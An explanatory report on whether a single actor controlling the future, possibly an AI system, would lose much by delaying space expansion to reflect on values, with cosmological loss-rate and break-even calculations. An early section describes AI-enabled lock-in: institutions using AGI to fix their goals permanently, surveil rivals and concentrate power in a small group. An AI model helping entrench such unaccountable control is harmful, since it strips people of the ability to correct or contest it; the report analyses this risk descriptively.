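# Would an actor who controlled the future wait before expanding into space? The argument from the small cost of delay

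## The question: one actor, the reachable universe, and when to begin

The cost of delay in settling space is a problem in the ethics of the very long term. The problem is what an actor able to send spacecraft to other stars and galaxies would lose by waiting, and whether anything gained during the wait could make up for the loss. Philosophers have mostly considered this question for humanity as a whole. It becomes simpler, and in some ways odder, when one decision-maker answers for everybody. This report calls that decision-maker, which does not exist today, the controller. The controller could be a person, a group or an AI system with enough power to decide alone what happens to every galaxy that spacecraft could settle.

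Suppose one actor controlled the future and had ships ready to launch. It could begin expanding this year, sending craft to settle other stars and then other galaxies, with instructions based on its current values. Or it could spend 500 years working out what is worth doing with the matter and energy it could reach before launching. Reflection is the usual name for such a period of thought before commitment.

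The online essay *For A Deep Reflection*, which argues for waiting, gives an example from population ethics of what reflection might change. Population ethics compares worlds with different numbers of people in them. Totalism ranks these worlds by adding up everybody's welfare, so a totalist controller might fill the galaxies with enormous numbers of barely happy minds. Critical-level theories set a threshold and count any life below it as a loss, even if the life is mildly pleasant. If a trillion minds each have a welfare of 1 and the threshold is 2, a totalist counts a gain of a trillion and a critical-level theorist counts a loss of a trillion. A controller who launched as a totalist and adopted a critical-level theory a century later would already have ships on their way to build what it now regarded as a catastrophe.

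The scenario needs an actor whose power lasts, because a controller who expected to lose power next year would have little use for a 500-year plan. *AGI and Lock-in* (2023) explains why artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as any particular human, might make lasting power possible. Rulers have always had to delegate to people with desires of their own, but AGI systems could do all the work that an institution needs in order to survive. Digital error correction could preserve an exact record of the institution's goals for millions of years, and copies in many places would survive any local disaster. If an AI system's values seemed to be drifting, the institution could start a fresh copy with the original values and consult it. An institution with uncontested economic and military dominance could also watch everyone else closely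 enough to stop them from building rival weapons or leaving to settle space on their own. The result would be lock-in, in which values or institutions are fixed so firmly that later people cannot change them. The paper claims that all this is feasible, not that it is likely, and it depends on someone first solving the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals their makers intend. Rose Hadshar, of the research group Forethought, described how a few people might gain such power in an interview with Zershaaneh Qureshi, recorded in December 2025. She warned that AI could leave a small group in de facto control of the world's politics and economy, through a deliberate seizure or more gradual steps.

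Assuming a single actor also removes competition from the problem. When several powers compete, one that waits may lose to one that doesn't. *How to make the future better* describes how a country or company might turn a temporary technological lead into permanent superiority by grabbing the solar system's unclaimed resources, with perhaps a billion times the energy that sunlight brings to Earth. An actor who controlled the future would have no such rival, at least on Earth, so it would need some other reason to hurry.

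### Why there is a deadline

Delay reduces the number of galaxies an actor can ever reach, because space is expanding and carrying them away. Toby Ord (2021), in *The Edges of Our Universe*, likens galaxies to marks on a stretching rubber band: one twice as far away recedes twice as fast. The expansion is also accelerating. On the standard cosmological model, ΛCDM, a constant "dark energy" drives the acceleration, and in the long run the distances between far-apart galaxies double about every 12 billion years. Because of this acceleration, light sent today towards a galaxy beyond a certain distance will never arrive, and spacecraft, being slower, can't reach even that far. If the expansion continued without accelerating, light could eventually pass any number of galaxies. The model has strong support, but Ord notes that the matter isn't settled.

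A light signal sent from here today could eventually reach anything currently within 16.5 billion light years. Ord calls this region the "affectable universe". It contains about 20 billion galaxies and between 10²¹ and 10²³ stars.

The observable universe is much larger than the affectable universe, though many discussions confuse the two. Its edge lies 46.4 billion light years away, and it contains everything whose light could have reached us since the Big Bang, 13.8 billion years ago. It grows as light has more time to reach us, while the affectable universe shrinks because light that leaves here later can't get as far. Each year about 25 more galaxies (strictly, the gas from which they will form) come into view, and about 3, roughly one part in five billion of the affectable universe, pass out of reach for good. The two radii always add up to 62.9 billion light years, the farthest that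 light released at the Big Bang could ever travel. We could still affect fewer than 5% of the galaxies that we can observe today.

After a galaxy leaves the reachable universe, its old light keeps arriving, growing dimmer and redder over time, but nothing sent from here can reach it anymore.

Gravity holds the Milky Way and the 54 other galaxies of the Local Group together against the expansion of space, so they will stay within reach. Everything outside the Local Group will be out of reach by about 150 billion years from now.

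The reachable universe is the part of the affectable universe that spacecraft could settle. It contains fewer than the full 20 billion galaxies because spacecraft travel slower than light. A craft that keeps up half the speed of light covers half the distance that light would, and so can reach an eighth of the volume. At a tenth of light speed, it can reach a thousandth. The size of the reachable universe therefore depends on engineering that nobody has yet done. Beyond 8.2 billion light years, even a ship at light speed could neither come home nor get a message back. About 2 billion galaxies lie within that distance, so a controller with nearly the fastest ships that physics allows would never hear from most of the galaxies it settled.

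### Counting the lives that delay forgoes

While the actor waits, stars burn whether or not anybody uses their light. In 2003 the philosopher Nick Bostrom tried to estimate this waste by counting the human lives that the unused energy could have supported. He counted only the Virgo Supercluster, the collection of galaxies that includes the Milky Way, which he took to contain about 10¹³ stars. All of them lie far inside the boundary of the affectable universe, so his figures don't depend on galaxies receding out of reach.

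His larger figure assumes that minds can run on computers. A planet-sized computer powered by one star might perform 10⁴² operations per second, while a human brain performs perhaps 10¹⁷ or fewer. With one such computer for each of its 10¹³ stars, the supercluster could run about 10³⁸ human minds at once. If a life lasts about a century, each century of delay means about 10³⁸ fewer lives, or about 10²⁹ per second.

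Someone who doubts that a computer could host a mind can use Bostrom's smaller figure. He assumes each star could support 10 billion biological humans, which gives 10²³ people alive at a time across the supercluster and a loss of more than 10¹³ potential lives for each second of waiting. He also mentions a much higher estimate of at least 10⁴⁶ lives lost per century, based on how fast the universe's usable energy runs down. He prefers not to rely on it because it assumes that a civilisation could have used all of that energy, and no known technology comes close to doing so.

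These are counts of lives that never begin. They don't measure how many lives remain possible afterwards, and a controller might not care about unborn people. To treat the counts as a loss of value, Bostrom assumes that the lives would be worth living, that each counts fully no matter how many others there are, and that a good counts equally whenever it occurs. Even with these assumptions, he put safety ahead of speed, because he estimated that reducing the risk of permanent ruin by one percentage point is worth a delay of over 10 million years.

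### Waiting in order to think

In *The precipice*, a book about threats to humanity's survival, Ord (2020) accepts that entire galaxies pass out of reach every year but denies that this calls for a rush. He recommends a strategy with three phases, which *What is existential security* reproduces. Humanity first reduces the risk of extinction or irreversible collapse to a low level and keeps it low. It then takes the time to work out which of the possible futures would be best, a phase Ord calls the Long Reflection. It starts building that future only after this reflection.

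Ord gives only a rough length for the long reflection. In passages from his book that MichaelA (2020) collects in *Quotes about the long reflection*, he guesses at "centuries (or more)" before any major irreversible change, and longer still before a decision on whether and how to settle other galaxies, which would take millions of years to reach anyway. Ordinary life and most kinds of progress would continue, and he compares the period to the Renaissance. Before each step that might lock in a large part of the future, people would need enough confidence in the broad shape of their aim, but they would not need to have finished the reflection. He urges this caution because, as he told Wiblin, Koehler and Harris (2020) in *Toby Ord on the precipice and humanity's potential futures*, such choices may well be impossible to revise.

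Others have suggested very different periods. William MacAskill, the Oxford philosopher who publicized the idea in interviews in 2018, imagined perhaps 10 billion people debating for 10,000 years, and on another occasion suggested a million years. At the short end, *For A Deep Reflection* suggests that AI might at some point drive more progress in a few years than unaided humans could in a thousand. The 500 years in the example are towards the lower end of this range.

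The proposal changes when a controller carries it out instead of humanity. Ord describes a public conversation that anybody may join or ignore, and in an interview with Andy Fitch he granted that many people would have other projects to pursue. He also hopes for a consensus that people would still accept a thousand years later. A controller can reflect in private, consult only those who agree with it, and stop when it likes. It can also make everyone wait, which Ord's humanity would find very hard. A reader of MichaelA's collection, signing as Sanjay, asked how anybody could stop people from taking irreversible steps on their own during the reflection. Sanjay thought a totalitarian world government could manage it, but assumed that nobody had that in mind. The controller scenario contains such a government. The same galaxies are lost whoever waits, but the benefit of waiting depends heavily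 on who does the reflecting.

### Later technology, later launch, later decision

People who argue about delaying space settlement often mean different kinds of delay. Bostrom was writing about delay in developing the technology, where people work slowly or carefully and so gain the means of settling space some years later than they might have. A controller who can already launch is past that stage, although it may acquire faster ships while it waits.

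Later launch means that the controller could send ships but holds them back. During the delay, galaxies at the edge of the reachable universe move out of reach and nearer stars burn unused. The 500-year choice is a case of later launch, and so is the Long Reflection as it applies to other galaxies.

A controller could instead launch at once and postpone only the decision about how to use the galaxies. Its ships would settle them, keep them safe, and await instructions. No galaxy would be lost by postponing the decision, though starlight would still go to waste wherever the settlers lacked the means or permission to store it. One reader's comment under *For A Deep Reflection* supports moral reflection alongside expansion but opposes any reflection that delays expansion for long. However, launching may not leave the decision open. *AGI and Lock-in* gives, as an example of lock-in, many independent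 groups sending out waves of settlers in different directions until global coordination becomes permanently impossible. A single fleet under one command is a different case, but it would also have to carry some instructions.

An impartial maximizer is a controller who wants the greatest total value, whoever enjoys it and whenever it occurs. On Ord's figures, such a controller seems able to wait a long time while losing very little. One reply is that it should claim the galaxies first and think afterwards, since it can then have both the galaxies and the time to think. Another is that waiting is dangerous, because the controller might lose its power or be destroyed before it has launched anything. Some critics, including the economist Robin Hanson in *‘Long reflection’ is crazy bad idea* (2021), reject the whole idea of a long pause.

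Controllers with other aims may not care about the size of the loss. One who expects to die within decades, or who wants the galaxies for personal enjoyment, has no obvious reason to give up anything now for a better use of them in the distant future. It might still leave undecided how to use whatever it doesn't want for itself, which would restore some of the benefit of waiting. The physics is also open to dispute, because the figure of one part in five billion covers only the galaxies that pass out of reach and omits the starlight that Bostrom counted.

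## The case that waiting costs an impartial maximizer almost nothing

An impartial maximizer has more reason than most controllers to mind losing galaxies, because it doesn't care who benefits or when, and so counts distant losses in full. The loss is also enormous in absolute terms. Ord points out that losing three galaxies a year means losing thousands of stars every second. On Bostrom's cautious figure of 10 billion people per star, one average galaxy could hold tens of billions of times today's population. A controller that thought for 500 years before launching would give up about 1,500 such galaxies.

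Someone who argues for waiting can accept all of this and reply that whatever the controller gains by waiting applies to every galaxy it still reaches. Suppose a year of thought lets it do better in each galaxy by one part in five billion. The improvement would be too small to notice in any single galaxy, but across 20 billion galaxies it adds up to the value of four galaxies, more than the three lost by waiting a year.

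A controller that wants the largest total therefore compares shares. The loss and the gain from waiting are both fractions of the same total, so the controller doesn't need to know how many lives the reachable universe could support. Ord works this out for humanity in general in *Shaping humanity's longterm trajectory*. He draws the future as a curve whose height is the value that exists at each moment, and the area under the curve is the value of the whole future. A delay slides the curve to the right. An "enhancement", his word for a lasting proportional improvement, stretches it upwards. He finds that comparing such changes often reduces to comparing two percentages, even when nobody knows how long or how valuable the future will be. Ord saw no need for haste in *The precipice* for the same reason: "it is this relative reduction in our potential that matters."

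### The break-even rule

Write *r* for the loss rate, meaning the share of reachable resources that one year of delay puts out of reach for good. On Ord's figure, *r* is one in five billion. A delay of *T* years then costs about *r* × *T*, and an impartial maximizer should be willing to wait if

expected proportional gain > *r* × *T*.

The right-hand side is the break-even gain, the improvement a delay must bring to make up for the value it loses. For a delay of 500 years, it is 500 divided by five billion, or one part in ten million, the same proportion as one centimetre in 100 kilometres.

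The gain on the left is an expected gain, so the controller doesn't have to be confident that reflection will help. A 1% chance of making the outcome 1% better is an expected gain of 0.01%, a thousand times the loss from the 500-year delay.

The simple rule works only while the loss is small. After a long delay the controller has noticeably fewer galaxies, and the improvement applies only to those that remain. If it has lost a fifth of them, it must do 25% better with the rest to break even. In the table below, the losses for delays of a million years or more are Ord's, and the two for shorter delays are calculated from his yearly rate.

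| Delay | Share of galaxies lost | Improvement needed to break even |
|---|---|---|
| 500 years | 0.00001% | 0.00001% |
| 10,000 years | 0.0002% | 0.0002% |
| 1 million years | 0.02% | 0.02% |
| 10 million years | 0.2% | 0.2% |
| 100 million years | 2% | 2.04% |
| 1 billion years | 20% | 25% |
| 10 billion years | 80% | five times as good |
| 150 billion years | 99.9999997% | over 300 million times as good |

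To make up for the delay, MacAskill's 10,000-year debate would need to improve the outcome by two parts in a million, and even his million-year version would need only a 0.02% improvement. By Ord's estimate, the loss reaches 1% only after about 50 million years, far longer than anyone has proposed to spend reflecting.

The speed of the controller's ships makes little difference to these shares. Slower ships reach fewer galaxies, but Ord finds that a given delay removes nearly the same proportion of them at any speed between 2% and 100% of the speed of light. Below about 2%, ships can't travel far enough for the uneven distribution of galaxies to average out, so the proportion lost depends on which galaxies lie nearby. Below about 0.2%, they may not escape the Milky Way, and the question of how many galaxies a delay loses mostly no longer applies.

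### Three ways to earn the gain

According to Ord, faster ships, a safer path to launch, and better use of each galaxy would each justify a year's delay if the improvement were one part in five billion.

He understates the first of them. Because reachable volume grows with the cube of speed, ships that are faster by one part in five billion reach about three parts in five billion more. If a controller's ships travel at half the speed of light, making them about 5 metres per second faster, roughly the pace of a bicycle, would make up for 500 years of delay. The possible gain shrinks as ships approach the speed of light. Going from 99% of light speed to light speed itself would add only 3% to the reachable volume.

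These numbers make faster ships look like a stronger reason to wait than they are, though. A controller could launch the ships it has and send better ones later. The second fleet would overtake the first on the way to the farthest galaxies, so by starting early the controller would lose only the resources used for the first fleet.

Bostrom weighed 10 million years of delay against a one-percentage-point reduction in existential risk, meaning the risk of human extinction or of permanent and drastic damage to humanity's prospects. He didn't spell out the arithmetic, but he contrasted delays of years or decades with the lifespan of galaxies, which runs to billions of years, and 10 million years is 1% of a billion. Ord's rate allows a longer delay, since 1% of the galaxies takes 50 million years to move out of reach. Some difference is to be expected, because Ord's figure is based on how many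 galaxies recede rather than how long they last. Even the figure less favorable to waiting would justify a delay of millions of years to reduce the risk by a single percentage point.

Raising the chance of survival by one percentage point can also increase the expected value of the future by more than 1%. In Ord's example, an action raises humanity's chance of surviving the dangers of the near term from 80% to 81%. That multiplies the expected value of the whole future by 81/80, a gain of 1.25%, because one point is 1/80 of the starting chance. For a controller with an 80% chance of launching successfully, raising that chance to 80.000008% would make up for the value lost in a 500-year wait, provided the wait did not add more danger than it removed.

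A controller that already felt safe would have to look to the third improvement, better use of the galaxies, for a reason to wait. Some people inspired by Bostrom have treated this improvement as secondary, because he told utilitarians, who want the greatest total welfare, that reducing existential risk should be their priority "number one, two, three and four." Forethought's *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026) argues that this priority is too narrow. It splits the benefit of any action into the part that comes from changing the chance of avoiding catastrophe and the part that comes from changing how good the future is if no catastrophe happens.

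Forethought gives the example of a strong world government that would cut the risk of extinction by engineered disease from 1% to zero, but would also make civilisation 5% worse forever. Someone who cared only about survival would set it up. Someone who also cared about how good the future would be would refuse, because a 99% chance of the full value is worth more than a certainty of 95% of it. The same reasoning applies to a controller deciding whether to wait. It could have removed nearly every threat to its survival and still have a great deal to gain from knowing what to build.

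How much the controller might gain by waiting depends on how much good plans differ in value. Forethought considers the hypothesis that the most efficient use of resources, which it nicknames "valorium", produces over a thousand times as much value as nearly all other uses people are likely to choose. If this were true and the controller had settled on an ordinary plan, a one in ten billion chance of finding the best plan during 500 years of reflection would be enough to outweigh the loss from the delay.

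The evidence for the hypothesis is thin, and Forethought stays agnostic. In one survey, over half the respondents rated the most intense experience of their lives at least twice as intense as the second most intense, which suggests that the best experiences may be far above the rest. But people in Forethought's straw polls generally refused a 50/50 gamble between death and an indefinitely long life of the best possible experiences. Forethought notes that this is also weak evidence, since people may refuse simply because they don't want to die. A controller doesn't need the hypothesis to justify waiting, though, because the delay would be well worth it even if it made the plan only 1% better.

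### The assumptions behind the argument

The calculation assumes that value adds up across people and places. Without this assumption, the loss from waiting is usually smaller. Some philosophers, for example, judge a population by its average welfare. On that view, leaving a galaxy unsettled forever loses nothing if its inhabitants would have been no happier than everyone else, so a controller who held this view would have even less reason to hurry than one who maximized total welfare.

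The calculation also assumes that settling a lost galaxy would have done good. If the controller's settlers were likely to fill it with misery, losing it would be a benefit of waiting. An impartial maximizer who suspected that its current plans might do more harm than good should want to wait even if reflection could never improve them, though cancelling the launch would be better still.

A more demanding condition is that the actor does not discount the future, that is, count a good for less the later it comes. With even a tiny discount, postponing the launch would reduce the value of everything that follows it, including all the galaxies still in reach. At a discount rate of one part in a million per year, this loss would be 5,000 times the loss from receding galaxies.

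Ord distinguishes two ways humanity's future could end. If the end comes from something outside humanity's control, such as the last stars burning out, a year's delay replaces a year of mature civilisation at the end with another year like the present. If humanity causes its own end, for example by inventing a technology that destroys it, a delay might postpone the end as well, and then the controller loses none of the good years.

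If the future ends at a fixed date, the loss from delay depends on how long that future is. If civilisation could last a trillion years, one year is one part in a trillion, which is 200 times smaller than Ord's loss rate, and the controller can ignore it. A future that long is physically possible, since new stars will keep forming for at least a trillion years. But if civilisation would last only a million years, a typical lifespan for a species, one year of delay loses one part in a million, and a 500-year delay would need a gain of 0.05% to make up for it. That gain is still modest, but it is 5,000 times what Ord's loss rate requires. So the figure of one part in five billion is right only for a controller that expects to last an extremely long time, as anyone planning to settle distant galaxies perhaps does.

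Finally, the calculation assumes linear value, meaning that twice the resources produce twice the value. Most people would reject this assumption first.

### If value saturates

Forethought describes a "common-sense utopia" in which 100 billion people at a time live wonderfully happy lives, on Earth or beyond it, with no war and hardly any suffering. Many people would say that this already has a large part of the value any future could have. Few would accept a 99.9% risk of painless human extinction for a 0.1% chance of something better. This attitude fits the view that value saturates, rising more and more slowly as resources grow. In the version Forethought considers, value depends on everyone's total welfare, summed as a totalist would, and always increases with that total but never passes a ceiling.

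A controller can think that extra happiness matters less when there is already a lot of it and still be impartial, because it doesn't care who is happy or when. The receding galaxies matter even less to this controller than to one that thinks extra happiness always matters equally.

Suppose, for example, that the value of settling *x* galaxies well is *x* / (*x* + 1,000,000), where 1 is the maximum possible value. A million galaxies would achieve half of it, and the 20 billion in the affectable universe would achieve 99.995%. If the controller waits 500 years and loses one ten-millionth of its galaxies, it loses about five trillionths of the value, which is 20,000 times smaller than the loss on the linear view. A controller who thought that common-sense utopia already achieved nearly all possible value could lose almost every galaxy outside the Milky Way and think it had lost very little.

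Most of the gains from reflection shrink along with the loss from waiting, so it doesn't follow that almost any reflection would now be worth the wait. If the controller learned during the 500 years how to make every life 10% happier, that would add 10% to the value of the future on the linear view. On this view it would add about 0.0005%, because the value is already close to its ceiling. An improvement in everyone's happiness still has to exceed one part in ten million to make up for the lost galaxies, because the ceiling reduces the gain and the loss in the same proportion.

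A ceiling on value makes mistakes worse relative to delay. If the controller launched with a wrong theory and filled the galaxies with something worthless, it would still lose nearly all the value there could be. It should therefore use the delay to make such a disaster less likely. Waiting 500 years would be worthwhile if it reduced the chance of a worthless future by more than five in a trillion, whereas a controller with linear value would need a reduction of about one in ten million. Saturating value therefore strengthens the case for reflection meant to catch errors, but does not change the case for reflection meant to get more happiness from each star.

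Forethought raises two difficulties for views of this kind, and both affect the cost of delay. One is that a theory that counts everyone's welfare has to include past people and any alien civilisations, and there may be vast numbers of aliens beyond our reach. Whatever the controller did would then change the universal total only slightly. Any smooth curve is nearly straight over a short enough stretch, so a controller with saturating value would behave much as though its value were linear, and the original break-even gain would apply again. Forethought also points out that it is odd for the right choice today to depend on how happy distant aliens are.

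The other difficulty concerns suffering. It seems plausible to many people that value has an upper limit, but not that it has a lower one. If one solar system full of torment is terrible, ten of them seem about ten times as terrible. Forethought estimates that roughly 10²² star systems are within reach. If a single well-run system comes near the upper limit while suffering keeps adding up, humanity's survival is bad in expectation when the probability that someone would devote all of those systems to suffering is even slightly more than one in 10²². Forethought offers this as a reason to doubt the view. A controller who accepted the view anyway would have to count each galaxy that receded out of reach as a gain, because nobody from here could ever fill it with suffering, and so might never launch.

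*Beyond Astronomical Waste* recalls a stranger argument, from an earlier post by the same author, for caring less about lost galaxies. Suppose someone who wants the greatest total welfare shares power with someone who mainly wants a comfortable life, and neither knows how large the universe is. They could agree that the first gets most of the power if the universe is immense and the second gets most of it if the universe is small. Both would welcome this deal because the first has far more at stake in a large universe. Physicists now think the resources within our reach are finite. Our universe is small compared with others that might have existed, so perhaps the person who wants the greatest total welfare should act as though they had made the deal and now owed the other most of the power.

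The author grants that a total utilitarian may not accept this, and the obvious objection is that nobody made the deal. Even if it were binding, it wouldn't change the break-even rule for an impartial maximizer, because it reduces the importance of the remaining galaxies as much as that of the lost ones. It might matter for a controller torn between several moral views, because the part that cares about scale would let the other parts decide, and they would care little about losing a few thousand galaxies.

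### Cheap does not mean useful

These calculations estimate what the controller would lose by waiting, and they don't show that it would gain anything. The break-even gain for a 500-year delay is tiny, but a controller that learned nothing in that time would still have lost 1,500 galaxies.

Ord counts an improvement as a genuine enhancement only if it wouldn't have come about anyway. If the settlers of distant galaxies would have discovered the same moral truth a few centuries after arriving, and been free to act on it, the controller gained very little by discovering it before the launch. Bostrom has suggested that many sufficiently good civilisations might drift towards the best possible course over time. If he is right, a controller whose values were good enough to begin with could launch at once and let its descendants correct the rest. Forethought doubts that such convergence is likely,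 and notes that a dictator might arrange never to hear the arguments that would change its mind. An impartial maximizer wouldn't want to do that, but it could accidentally put its settlers in the same position by giving them instructions they couldn't revise. Reflection before launch is therefore most valuable where the launch would cause lock-in.

A delay can be better than no delay and still be longer than the best one. Suppose the controller learns everything it will ever learn in the first ten years, and that this makes its plans 10% better. Waiting 500 years would then gain a million times as much as it lost, but the last 490 of those years would be wasted. The controller should keep reflecting only as long as the *next* year is likely to improve its plans by more than one part in five billion.

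Even this stricter test can permit a long wait. Suppose that the best plan would be twice as good as the current one, and that each century of thought closes half of the remaining gap. The yearly gain from waiting would then fall below the yearly loss after about 2,400 years. If the best plan were only 1% better than the current one, the controller should still wait for about 1,800 years. The stopping point is more sensitive to the speed of thought. If AI systems closed half the gap every decade instead, a controller whose best plan was twice as good should launch after about 270 years. These numbers are only illustrations, since nobody knows how fast moral understanding improves or whether it improves so regularly. But they suggest that a faster thinker should wait for less time, and that 500 years might be too long for a controller with very capable AI.

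Few reasonable controllers could be certain of gaining nothing by waiting. To refuse a 500-year wait on these terms, a controller would have to put the chance of finding a plan twice as good below one in ten million, and most people are less sure than that about their ethics. *Beyond Astronomical Waste* also proposes looking for sources of value much larger than anything that settling this universe could provide, and a controller that had thought only about galaxies wouldn't know whether such sources existed. But a maximizer might be certain of gaining nothing, perhaps because somebody had built it with a fixed goal and no doubts about it. If its ships were also as good as they would ever be, and waiting made it no safer, it would have no use for the extra years and would launch today to save the three galaxies.

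## The case for claiming galaxies first and deciding their use later

A controller with no doubts about its goal would launch its ships at once. On one view, a controller full of doubts should do the same, but instruct its ships to claim each galaxy, keep others out and otherwise leave it alone. The controller could then reflect at home for 500 years and transmit its conclusions. If this worked, it would keep the 1,500 galaxies it would have lost by waiting.

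### Reaching billions of galaxies from one solar system

Armstrong and Sandberg (2013), in *Eternity in six hours*, asked whether humanity could start settling every galaxy within reach using the resources of a single solar system. Nobody can build the machines they describe. They allowed any technology that copies something nature already does, and they assumed that people will eventually automate every task. Because an acorn weighs about a gram and grows into a large structure that makes more acorns, they thought a 30-gram machine, including its AI and manipulator arms, could land on an asteroid, copy itself and build whatever it needed. Their upper limit was 500 tonnes, from a cautious 1980 design for a self-copying probe.

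The energy would come from a swarm of solar collectors, which machines would build by taking Mercury apart. Each new collector would power the mining of more material. Armstrong and Sandberg calculated that the job would take 31 years, starting from one square kilometre of panels and allowing five years to process each batch of material and put it into orbit. Electromagnetic launchers would then send the probes out of the solar system, so each probe would carry fuel only for stopping. The mass of fuel needed to stop grows very steeply with speed, which limits how fast the probes can travel.

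| Launch speed (share of light speed) | Method of stopping | Mass of each probe | Galaxies within reach | Launch time, 30-gram machine | Launch time, 500-tonne machine |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | fission rocket | 35 tonnes | 116 million | 30 minutes | 938 years |
| 80% | fusion rocket | 15 tonnes | 762 million | 6 hours | 11,400 years |
| 99% | antimatter rocket | 5 kg | 4.13 billion | 2.3 hours | 4,390 years |
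| 99% | no rocket | 1 kg | 4.13 billion | 24 minutes | 754 years |

The probe masses assume the 30-gram machine, and the launch times are how long the swarm would have to devote all its power to launching. The six hours in the paper's title are therefore the worst case for the small machine. The probe without a rocket would rely on the expansion of space to slow it down, which works best for the most distant galaxies.

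Even the largest count in the table is far below Ord's 20 billion. Part of the gap comes from a lower estimate of how many galaxies there are. Most of the rest comes from coasting, since a probe that never fires its engines between launch and arrival loses speed as space expands. *Space races* (Sandberg 2018) reports that a probe launched at half the speed of light would get 86% farther if it stopped every billion years to get back up to speed. That would put more than six times the volume, and so about six times as many galaxies, within reach.

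Armstrong and Sandberg say their weakest assumptions are rocket efficiency and the amount of dust between galaxies. At 99% of light speed, a speck weighing about a billionth of a gram would destroy a probe, so they would send 40 probes to each galaxy to get one through. The number needed grows exponentially with the dust's density. If there were ten times as many large grains, by their formula they would need hundreds of trillions of probes for the farthest galaxies, and they concede that it would be hard to get beyond the Local Group.

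The mass of each machine matters just as much. Launching 500-tonne machines would use the swarm's whole output for between 754 and 11,400 years. The controller would still be launching them when its 500 years of reflection ended, so it could hardly claim everything before reflecting.

### Faster ships and second fleets

Armstrong himself recommended patience. In *To reduce astronomical waste* he advised doing the research first, taking plenty of time over it, and then going very fast. Probes would spend billions of years in flight, so a small gain in speed makes up for a late start. Sandberg gives the condition for a later ship to arrive first. If the distance is *L*, the earlier ship's speed is *v*₁ and the later ship's is *v*₂, the later ship wins when its delay is shorter than

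*L* × (1/*v*₁ − 1/*v*₂).

On a journey of a billion light years at close to the speed of light, travelling one part in a billion faster makes up for leaving a year later. Making up for a 500-year delay requires travelling about one part in two million, or 150 metres per second, faster.

The controller can get this gain without delaying its slower ships, since faster ones can follow them. One reader of Armstrong's essay suggested warning the first colonists that they might not be the first to arrive. By Sandberg's formula, if one fleet left at 80% of light speed and another followed 500 years later at 99%, the second would overtake the first after about 2,100 light years, well inside the Milky Way.

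An early fleet might also lose territory to a better kind of probe that leaves later. Armstrong and Sandberg's probes are inert in flight and have to spread from star to star after they arrive. The online essay *Relativistic Colonization* proposes probes that gather material and copy themselves in flight, so that they arrive as a broad front and settle a whole galaxy in one pass. Suppose these leave 10,000 years after the inert probes and travel at the same speed. The essay gives the inert probes a lead of 20,000 years on arrival, although at equal speeds the lead would be 10,000. Even with 20,000 years, they could spread over only about a sixth of the disc of a galaxy like ours before the later probes took the rest.

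Commenters doubted that such probes could work. Anything a probe picks up has to be accelerated to the probe's speed, which takes a great deal of energy. The essay also predicts that societies on board will keep improving their engines, but a probe at 99.9% of light speed has about three and a half times the kinetic energy it would have at 99%, and is less than 1% faster.

A controller would lose little if its later ships overtook its earlier ones, because it would own both. Overtaking could even help, since the later ships could arrive first with better instructions. But this would fail wherever the early ships had already landed and refused to give way. Sandberg assumes that nobody can profitably seize resources that another party holds, because the holder could destroy them instead of giving them up. If so, a fleet acting on outdated instructions might be as hard to remove as an enemy's.

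### Orders sent at the speed of light

A controller that changes its mind doesn't need faster ships if it can send new orders, because a signal travels faster than any ship. Suppose a probe leaves at a fraction *f* of light speed and the controller transmits *T* years later. After *t* years, the probe has gone *f* × *t* light years and the signal has gone *t* − *T*. The two distances are equal when *t* = *T*/(1 − *f*), so the signal overtakes the probe at a distance of

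*T* × *f*/(1 − *f*) light years.

If an actor launched a probe at 99% of light speed, reflected for 500 years, and then sent new orders at light speed, the orders would overtake the probe 49,500 light years away (500 × 0.99/0.01). Andromeda, the nearest large galaxy to ours, is about 2.5 million light years away, so the orders would reach it and every large galaxy beyond it before the probe did.

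Claiming galaxies first would also work with longer reflections. After MacAskill's 10,000-year debate, the signal would pass the probe at 990,000 light years, well short of Andromeda. After a million years of reflection, it would pass the probe at 99 million light years. Probes would arrive before the signal and have to wait for orders only in the few thousand galaxies closer than that, out of 20 billion in the affectable universe. Probes in the Milky Way would have to wait even after a 500-year reflection, but never for more than 500 years. The controller has no need to hurry there, because gravity keeps the Local Group within reach.

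This arithmetic assumes that a probe can receive the orders, check that they are genuine and carry them out. Receiving them in flight would be difficult. Armstrong and Sandberg give each probe a cross-section of one square centimetre so that it hits less dust, which leaves no room for a large antenna. A signal that catches up with a probe moving at 99% of light speed also arrives with its wavelength stretched about 14 times. It would be easier to repeat the message until the probe had landed and built a receiver, perhaps with relay stations along the way. On Sandberg's figures, light can reach about two billion light years farther than coasting probes launched at 99% of light speed, so a controller could keep sending orders to its farthest settlements for roughly two billion years.

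Authentication is harder, because the probes must be able to recognise their owner. Anyone who stole or forged the owner's credentials could take over every galaxy the probes had claimed. The controller could prevent this by making its first orders final, but then it could not decide later how to use the galaxies.

How long settlement would have to wait depends on who does the deliberating. In an online discussion, the AI researchers Lukas Finnveden and Paul Christiano agreed that deliberation at computer speed would be much faster than settling space, so it could finish before the delay made any difference. Finnveden suggested that deliberation by biological humans might be so slow that the fastest possible settlement should begin first. Christiano accepted that human deliberation would have to come late. He estimated that each year of delay would lose about a billionth of the total value,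 which is five times Ord's loss rate but still tiny. He guessed that speed would matter at first, mainly for nearby stars, if whoever arrived first became the owner.

Christiano imagined humans deliberating for ten years or more, perhaps for a generation, but conceded that this might be unrealistic. His best guess, which he didn't think especially likely, was that people would quickly reach agreements protecting the shares of anyone who took years or decades to decide. A controller wouldn't need such agreements because it would have no rivals. If it reflected at machine speed, it might finish in a few years and lose perhaps a dozen galaxies by waiting to expand. If it wanted to consult living people for centuries, claiming galaxies first would save more of them.

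### Gather now, spend later

Some physicists and philosophers have argued that an advanced civilisation should gather resources early and use them extremely late. Sandberg, Armstrong and Ćirković (2017), in *That is not dead which can eternal lie*, suggested that we see no aliens because they have already claimed their region of space and are waiting for the universe to cool. They called this the "aestivation hypothesis", after the word for sleeping through a hot season.

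The argument starts from Landauer's principle, that the minimum energy needed to erase one bit of information is proportional to the temperature of the surroundings. A well-designed computer can avoid most erasures, but it still has to erase bits to correct errors. The faint radiation left over from the Big Bang now keeps space at about 2.7 degrees above absolute zero. This temperature falls as space expands, and after about 1.4 trillion years it levels off at around 10⁻³⁰ degrees. A joule of energy saved until then would allow about 10³⁰ times as many erasures. The mass of the Earth, turned into energy at that time, could support more computation than the whole observable universe could today.

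Sandberg and colleagues mention that it might make sense to start computing earlier, when space cools to about a hundred-millionth of a degree above absolute zero in around 270 billion years. Further cooling would not make error correction any easier. Even at that temperature, a joule would power hundreds of millions of times more computation than it does now. Ord adds that nobody may ever be able to build hardware that works reliably at the coldest temperatures.

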